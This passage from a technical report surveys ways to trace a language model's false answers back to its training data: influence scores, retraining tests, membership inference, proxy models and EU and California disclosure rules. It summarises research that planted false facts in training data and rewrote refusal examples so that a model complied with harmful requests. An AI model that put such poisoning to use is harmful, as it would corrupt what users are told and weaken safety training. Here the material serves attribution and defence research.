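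Yu and colleagues therefore calculated gradients from the log-odds and averaged the scores of only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. The table shows the recall of a simple method that multiplies gradients, in a test with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

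Across all settings, the two changes together raised the recall of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the simple product of gradients. TRAK already starts from log-odds gradients but then multiplies each document's score by a factor of roughly $1-p$ to return to cross-entropy. Dropping that factor improved TRAK's results.

The gains may be smaller in a real investigation, because CATT tests single-token answers that a model learned in fine-tuning. The number of tokens to keep is also easier to choose when researchers already know which documents are correct, and the best number was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions.

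The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on such labels. Using the dataset of real facts from Akyürek and colleagues, they removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in factual accuracy, averaged over eight training runs. With the largest removals, log-odds gradients increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Combining log-odds gradients with keeping only the top tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Keeping only the top tokens made at most six points of difference in this test, so changing the loss seems to be the more general improvement. Because the test removed documents in groups, it doesn't show whether the scores can identify a single responsible page.

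### Tests that trace false answers

Most of these experiments trace correct answers, and their results may not apply to errors. When a wrong answer is a guess, there may be no source document to find.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception. It planted false facts in the training data by replacing names with related ones, such as Microsoft with Google. With Llama 3.1 8B, gradient similarity ranked 62.6% of the supporting documents in the top 50, compared with 31.3% for BM25. Similarity of the model's hidden states, a simpler measure, ranked 62.5% of them in the top 50.

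BM25 did worse here than in CATT because the replacements broke the word overlap between the questions and the documents. It should still be good at finding a page that says "Sydney is the capital of Australia" when a model makes that error, since the wording is nearly the same. Gradient methods are more useful when the source phrases the claim differently.

Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, also planted errors, this time in news summaries. In one case they replaced "England" with "China" in about half of the summaries of articles that mentioned England. The trained model made the same substitution in new summaries, and the researchers used five of these errors to search for the altered training examples.

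They scored each method by its mean average precision, which is 100 when every altered example ranks above all the others. TracIn scored 3.2 and BM25 12.9. Their own method scored 93.2. It trains one copy of the model for a few steps on the wrong summaries and another copy on corrected versions. Each training example $z$ then receives the score

$$S(z) = L(z,\theta_{\text{corrected}}) - L(z,\theta_{\text{wrong}})$$

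A high score means the model fits the example better after training on the errors than after training on the corrections. The method then trains a classifier on the highest- and lowest-scoring examples to find others like them. In one of the four cases, leaving out the comparison with corrected summaries reduced precision from 96.4 to 17.7.

An investigator can apply the same idea to "Sydney" by looking for documents that raise its probability relative to "Canberra". A page that makes both cities more likely would rank highly in an ordinary search for influence on "Sydney", but it wouldn't explain why the model produced the wrong one. The investigator needs the correct answer to make this comparison, and usually has it by this stage.

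Ladhak and colleagues then tried the method on errors they had not planted. They corrected 20 summaries that named people not mentioned in the original *New York Times* articles, removed the 50,000 training examples that the method scored highest, and retrained the model. The share of summaries with such names fell from 18.1% to 5.2%. Removing the same number of examples chosen by BM25 reduced it only to 14.8%, and removing those chosen by TracIn made almost no difference.

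This is good evidence that tracing can help correct false outputs, but the errors were departures from a supplied article rather than false information the model had learned about the world. The training data also contained many examples of the same mistake. The researchers acknowledge that removing examples may not help when an error comes from a misleading pattern rather than faulty text.

### When attribution methods disagree

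An investigator might run several attribution methods to be more confident in the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks, with 1,000 documents for each combination. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's vectors representing meaning, or shared words.

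Agreement was low between families and only partial within them. For example, rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on meaning. The patterns were similar across models, so the disagreement doesn't seem to be specific to one model.

The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, only when both methods came from the same family. For methods from different families, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used meaning. The study suggests that methods can agree about pairs of documents even when their full rankings differ.

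That interpretation needs care because the test fits a separate weight for each question, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranked every document in the reverse order of another method would count as perfectly predictable from it. Reversals on some questions could explain why plain gradients and Hessian-adjusted gradients predicted each other well but had almost no average rank correlation. An investigator should compare the ranked lists directly instead of relying on this measure.

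If two gradient methods rank the same page highly, their agreement adds little evidence, since they use much of the same information. Agreement between BM25 and a gradient method is more informative, but both scores may reflect the same wording. Disagreement doesn't prove that either method has failed, because a page can state a claim without having much influence on the model.

### What retraining can check

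Researchers can test an influence score directly by retraining the model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left one example out of one training step, completed the run and measured the effect on the final model. They then compared these effects with estimates calculated from the steps of the original run.

For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.37–0.48, depending on the learning rate. The estimates assumed plain gradient descent, but the researchers had trained the model with AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Correcting this mismatch raised the correlation to 0.73–0.84. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67.

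Higher learning rates made the estimates less accurate. In tests on small image classifiers, accuracy also fell as the number of training steps after the example increased. Estimates for a page used early in a large model's pretraining could therefore be much less accurate than these figures suggest.

Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch with eight random seeds in *Learned, Then Lost*. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a training batch with a row containing a short passage. Models with the same seed were identical until that step, so the researchers could measure the effect of training on one passage rather than another.

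Fifty steps later, the models trained on a given passage predicted it better by about 0.04 nats per token, or about a 4% higher probability for each token. By the end of training, the researchers detected no difference. The experiment could have missed effects below 0.025 nats for one passage and 0.079 for the other. It also tested only a single exposure early in training, so a repeated page, or one seen near the end, might have a more lasting effect.

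Replacing the row also moved the final weights 44% as far as changing the random seed did. A small edit can therefore alter a model in ways largely unrelated to the text's content. If an investigator removes one page, retrains once and finds that the model's answer has changed from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the claim on that page may not have caused the change.

Random initialisation and the order of the data cause further variation. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn are inconsistent when the training data is shuffled. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how a document changes the distribution of outputs over many training runs. Some documents can change that distribution greatly without changing its average.

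Variation between training runs makes the effect of a single page hard to test. Suppose the probability a model assigns to "Sydney" averages 0.40 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and removing one page lowers the average to 0.38. An investigator would need about 390 runs with the page and 390 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If removing a large group of pages lowered the average to 0.20, about five runs of each kind would be enough.

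### Removing documents and rewriting them

Even removing a large group of training examples may not change a model's behaviour. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples by their apparent contribution to habits such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing random examples, whichever ranking method they used. The main exception was refusing harmful requests.

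Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already acquired most of these habits before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A factual error learned in pretraining might likewise remain even if every related fine-tuning example were removed.

Their methods worked better when the researchers knew the source. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice that made a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They then removed 6,000 examples and retrained the model.

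| How they chose the examples to remove | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 12.2% |
| A classifier trained on the model's activations | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 0.0% |

Choosing which examples to remove by their EK-FAC scores worked barely better than choosing at random, while choosing them by reading worked almost perfectly. An investigator should read the examples as well as score them when the suspect text is recognisable, such as a false claim about a capital.

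Researchers can also rewrite the examples with the highest scores. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compared this with deleting the examples or giving them more weight, in a study of how four models learn to decline unanswerable questions. Each intervention changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deletion and extra weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses reliably made the models decline more or less often, as intended, and usually had a larger effect than rewriting random examples.

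In a further test, on safety, rewriting training examples lowered a model's score much more than deleting them did. The model first scored 0.841 on a benchmark of harmful requests, where a higher score is safer. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to support refusal lowered the score to 0.825, and deleting random examples lowered it to 0.806. Rewriting the refusal examples to encourage compliance lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for rewriting random examples.

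The scores therefore helped locate examples where a change would matter, but rewriting those examples doesn't test the influence estimate itself, because it teaches the model something new. The formula predicts only the effect of giving the original text more or less weight. If an investigator changed "Sydney" to "Canberra" on a thousand pages and the error disappeared, the added true statements might have fixed an error that the original pages didn't cause.

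An investigator could separate these effects by training one model without the thousand pages and another with those pages corrected. The investigator should also train a third model after making the same corrections to a thousand other pages that call Sydney the capital, chosen at random from text search results. If those corrections worked just as well, the influence scores would be no better than the text search for choosing which pages to correct.

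## Diagnosis when the training corpus is closed

Searching a corpus, scoring its documents and retraining without some of them all require access to the corpus, and most developers of commercial models keep theirs private. An outsider can still rerun the prompt, reword it and remove passages from it. If the model answers "Sydney" every time, the error probably comes from the weights, but the outsider has only indirect evidence of whether the training text was false, sparse or skewed.

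### What an outsider can't see

A complete list of training documents would supply only part of the missing information. Developers often repeat some sources and sample others lightly, so a page's effect depends on how often it was sampled. The order of the documents can matter too. In Speck and Shepard's GPT-2 experiment, the effect of one early passage was undetectable by the end of training. Filters may have removed the false pages that an outsider finds online, or the accurate pages that would have corrected them. Some training text was never on the public web, such as licensed archives, answers that contractors wrote for tuning, and synthetic text from another model. If another model wrote "Sydney is the capital of Australia" in a synthetic quiz, a web search wouldn't find that quiz.

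Outsiders also often can't read token probabilities or a chat product's system prompt, which may contain instructions or retrieved text that contribute to the error. Deleting the visible prompt would leave that text in place. Outsiders can test for its influence by sending the same question to the same model through the API, with no system prompt or a neutral one. If the error mostly disappears, something in the chat product contributed to it.

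### A false page on the web

Suppose a model calls Sydney the capital of Australia, and an outsider finds a travel blog that says the same. The blog can explain the error only if the blog existed before the developer collected the data, the crawler fetched it and the filters kept it. Training on the blog must also have made the model more likely to answer "Sydney", and that effect must have lasted through the rest of training. The blogger may even have copied the false statement from a chatbot.

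When a mistake is common, finding a web page that repeats it is weak evidence that false training text caused a model's error. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, and an outsider starts with a 30% probability that false training text is the cause. If it is, the chance that a web page makes the same claim is 95%. If it isn't, the chance is still 90%, because people often make this mistake. By Bayes' rule, finding such a page raises the probability only to about 31%.

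A very specific error is more informative. Suppose a model gives a wrong birthday for an obscure chemist, and one web page gives the same wrong date. To use invented numbers, such a page might exist 90% of the time if false text caused the error, but only 5% of the time otherwise. Finding it would raise the probability that false text caused the error from 30% to about 89%. The 89% covers false text from any page, and the developer may have collected the date from another page that this one copied.

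### Inferring whether a document was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular document was in its training data. The simplest method labels the document a member if the model's loss on it falls below a chosen cutoff, because training lowers the loss on the text it uses. But predictable text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Other methods try to correct for this, for example by comparing the loss with how much a standard compression program can shrink the text. Most of these methods need token probabilities.

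*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to test these methods. A coin toss decides whether to draw a document from the training data or from unseen text, and the method gives the document a score. An AUROC of 0.5 again means the method does no better than chance. The test is fair only if the two sets of documents are otherwise alike, and many earlier tests failed this condition. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A classifier learned to tell the old articles from the new ones just by counting words, without using the language model. It caught 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members.

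Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by taking Pythia models partway through training and comparing documents they had already been trained on with documents that came later. Developers shuffle their data, so the two sets should be alike, and word-based classifiers confirmed this by scoring about 0.5. Six published membership methods, tested on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.487 and 0.513. None was significantly better than chance.

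The researchers also measured what share of members each method caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members. The best result was 2.5%, for one method on the smallest model. If an outsider gives the travel blog a 10% chance of being in the training data and this method flags it, the probability rises only to about 22%. The study tested no model above 7 billion parameters, so much larger commercial models may behave differently.

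Partial copies also make it hard to test whether a document was in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that such tests barely beat guessing on pretraining data, partly because documents inside and outside the training set shared so much text. An outsider tracing a false claim will often face this problem, because blogs copy from each other. Rezaei and Liu's *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) found that tests often mislabelled documents that closely resembled a training document. It concluded that the tests can identify a group of similar examples that a model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which of them it trained on.

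### Stronger membership tests

A more powerful method trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models. Using 128 for each target, they reached an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.70 on models with up to 1 billion parameters, trained once on each document. Repetition raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74 when they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

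These results show that some information about membership remains in the weights, but an outsider can't easily use it. The reference models need an architecture and training setup like the target's and data from the same distribution, and commercial developers withhold these details. Training the reference models would also be extremely expensive.

Text from fine-tuning is easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.83 across six datasets, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier method. Its method also needs a reference model, and methods without one scored only about 0.6.

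*Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) reports an even higher average, 0.87, on six models including GPT-4o. The method quizzes each model and uses only its answers, so it would be very useful to an outsider if the result held for ordinary pretraining documents. But given the history of flawed benchmarks, anyone relying on such a score should first check that a classifier with no access to the model can't do as well on the same documents.

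Testing many documents together is more promising than testing one. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester combines evidence from multiple documents. For example, if a method has an AUROC of 0.55 on single documents, averaging its scores over about 100 documents would raise this to 0.90, assuming that the scores are independent and normally distributed. An outsider might therefore establish that a developer trained on a travel site without being able to tell whether the training data included a particular page.

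*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that a test can't serve as proof unless we know how often it would wrongly flag a model that never saw the text. Outsiders usually have no such model to measure this on. The paper treats three kinds of evidence as sounder: random canaries, watermarks and data extraction. To plant a canary, an author picks one sentence at random from, say, 1,000 similar ones and publishes only that one. If a model later assigns that sentence the lowest loss of the 1,000, this is evidence that the model trained on it, with a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

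None of these methods helps much with "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Nobody chose the sentence at random before publishing it, so tests that rely on random choice don't apply. Data extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce its training text, is weak evidence here because a model could easily produce such a short sentence without having been trained on it. Even proof that a document was in the training data would not show whether it affected the answer.

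### Open corpora as stand-ins

Researchers who can't search a closed corpus often search a public one instead, as Ni and colleagues did when they used Wikipedia to study ChatGPT's errors. A public substitute is most useful for broad comparisons. For example, if several open web corpora mention Australia with Sydney ten times as often as with Canberra, a closed corpus drawn from similar web crawls probably has a similar imbalance.

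An open corpus used as a stand-in for a closed one is a poor guide to any single page, but it can support a conclusion about many pages. If each page in the open corpus has a 10% chance of also being in the closed one, a single false page is probably absent. But if 50 pages contain the same false claim and their chances are independent, there is a 99.5% chance that the closed corpus contains at least one of them. In practice the chances are not independent, since one quality filter could remove all 50. Public web corpora also provide little evidence about licensed, synthetic or tuning data.

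### Open models as proxies

An outsider can also ask the same question of a model whose training corpus is public. If that model also answers "Sydney", OLMoTrace or a similar tool can find matching documents in its corpus. These may explain the open model's error, but the closed model may have made the same mistake for a different reason.

Another approach is to estimate documents' influence on a closed model from the gradients of a proxy model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained proxies on the same data as a target model and calculated TRAK scores from the proxies. They then trained the target's architecture on 50 random subsets of the data and measured how well the scores predicted the results. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

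| Target | Proxy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Same architecture and size | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two-thirds the size | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 model 3% of the size | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | Same architecture and size | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet, 1.5% of the size | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18, 2.3 times the size | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.05 |

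Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy's similarity to the target in architecture matters more than its similarity in size. The evidence comes mainly from images, because every text proxy was a version of GPT-2. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so sending a commercial model many queries may not compensate for a wrong guess about its design. Even a proxy with the same design as GPT-2 reached only 0.17.

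The larger obstacle is that the method assumes access to the full training data. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left closed data out of their study. Their approach would suit a company that fine-tuned a commercial model on its own documents, has no access to the weights, and wants to know which documents contributed to an error. The company may not need to train a proxy, because GPT-2's scores were about as accurate before fine-tuning (0.18) as after (0.16). This also suggests that the scores partly reflect resemblance between texts rather than what a particular model learned from them.

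### Asking the model for its source

Users often ask a chatbot where it learned something. The model can't look this up, because ordinary training changes the weights without recording which document caused which change. It generates the name of a source in the same way as the rest of its answer, so it may name an invented page or a famous one that seems to fit, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Andrej Karpathy.

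A citation is more useful when the model used a search tool, because the cited page may have been in its context. The user can check whether the page makes the false claim, then rerun the prompt without the page. If the claim came from the weights, the named source is at most a lead, because even if it exists and contains the claim, the user has learned no more than a web search could have shown.

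Developers could make such answers more reliable by changing how they train the model. In 2024, Khalifa and others proposed source-aware training, which teaches a model to link facts to document identifiers and cite those identifiers. An outsider can't add this training to a finished commercial model.

### Ranking candidate sources

Sometimes an outsider has a limited set of candidate documents, such as a publisher's archive, and wants to know which one best explains a model's answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) introduces FakeWiki, a benchmark for this task. Three language models wrote its 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places and other subjects, with five short questions for each.

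The researchers added paraphrases and new articles written around the answers. They also created "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that only looks for similar text would rank anti-documents highly. They then continued pretraining nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants, but not on the questions.

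The table shows how often at least one correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. SteerFuse combines a search by meaning with a comparison between the answer and the model's activations as it processes each document. The researchers trained ScoringModel, a small network, on answers whose sources they already knew, and tested it on different articles.

| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
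|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| With many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirectly or in several steps | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel did best in every row, but even it usually missed the source of an answer to an indirect question. Like SteerFuse, it also used the models' hidden states, which a commercial interface doesn't provide, so an outsider would have to rely on text search. The text search results are optimistic, because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven searches separately for each model and type of question. But they left out BM25, which has done well at finding supporting documents in other studies. Their only test of shared wording, MinHash, measures the overlap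 between whole texts, so it is badly suited to matching a short answer with a long article.

The benchmark's candidates also always include a correct source. An outsider can't assume this when the corpus is closed, and the methods would return ten documents even if the real source were missing. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence of support within the candidate set but does not definitively establish what caused the answer.

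### Evidence that refutes a claim

*HART* also retrieves documents for false statements, but it searches for evidence about whether a statement is true. Its collection contains 34,943 texts from Wikipedia and official websites. Given "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a successful search would return a page that names Canberra as the capital. That page would help correct the error, but the model is unlikely to have learned the false claim from it.

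In tests on two models, HART's top result matched the annotated evidence for 80% and 75% of false passages, compared with about 10% for BM25. The study calls this process "causal tracing" but did not test whether the models had trained on any of the retrieved texts or whether removing them would change an answer.

HART's annotations attribute about 84% of the false passages to one cause, fabrication. A program that always chose fabrication would therefore be right about as often as HART's classifier, which scored 83.3% on its validation data.

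### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the required form. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August.

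Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency, while the Phi-4 document scored 33%.

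A summary can score high without giving an outsider enough detail to trace an answer to its source. Bria AI's summary scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness, but the company said it used only licensed data, and the template requires very little detail about licensed data. The table compares what an investigator would need with what the template requires.

| What an investigator needs to trace "Sydney" | What the EU template requires |
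|---|---|
| The text of each page, or at least its address | Names of large public datasets and the top 10% of scraped domains by size |
| How much weight each source had in training | The total amount of text, in one of three broad ranges |
| Which pages the quality filters removed | A general description of how the developer removed illegal content and respected copyright opt-outs |
| The text of licensed archives | Whether the developer has licences, and for what types of media |
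| The synthetic text | The models that generated it |

The middle range for the amount of text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold difference. The list of domains is more informative, but a small travel blog may not be big enough to appear on it, so its absence wouldn't rule it out as a source. If the blog is listed, an outsider knows that the developer used something from the site, but not whether this included the page about Sydney or how many other sites made the same claim.

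California's AB 2013 has similar limits. The law requires high-level summaries of datasets but doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A summary might identify a data source and the period of collection. xAI is challenging the law, and on 18 November 2026 it asked a federal appeals court to overturn a judge's refusal to temporarily block enforcement against the company. The court had not published a decision by 28 November.

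Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosures of this kind can't create accountability while the practices and reasoning behind the datasets stay hidden. Developers have not made up for this by voluntarily disclosing more. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100, fell from 58 to about 40 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

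### Secrecy and searches on request

Developers regard how they choose and prepare data as a trade secret. The European Commission accepted this when it designed the template, which doesn't require the exact mix of sources because that could show competitors how a developer curates its data. Developers probably also keep their data secret because of legal risk, since one purpose of the summaries is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Releasing all the data could also expose personal information or breach licence terms.

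A developer could keep the corpus private and still answer questions about it. The Commission recommends a limited, voluntary version of this, in which copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest can ask whether the developer used protected content from a domain that isn't on the published list. The answers would not cover individual claims. To investigate "Sydney", an outsider would need a search of the text itself that returns counts for the true and false claims and a sample of the matching passages.

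Such a search is technically feasible. Infini-gram's index uses seven bytes per token, so an index of 20 trillion tokens would take about 140 terabytes, which a large developer could easily store. But a public search box could leak the corpus, because someone could recover a document by extending a phrase one word at a time. The developer might give the public only approximate counts, limit the number of searches, and show the passages to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.

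A regulator could also take on this role. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office can now demand documents from developers and obtain access to models for evaluation. But under the Commission's notice, the AI Office will not check individual works when it supervises the summaries, so an outsider can't expect it to search for a particular page.

An auditor would also need to check that the search covers the whole corpus. The auditor could search for documents the developer is known to have used, such as text supplied under a licence, without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the index were missing a random 5% of the corpus, searching for 60 such documents would have about a 95% chance of revealing the gap.
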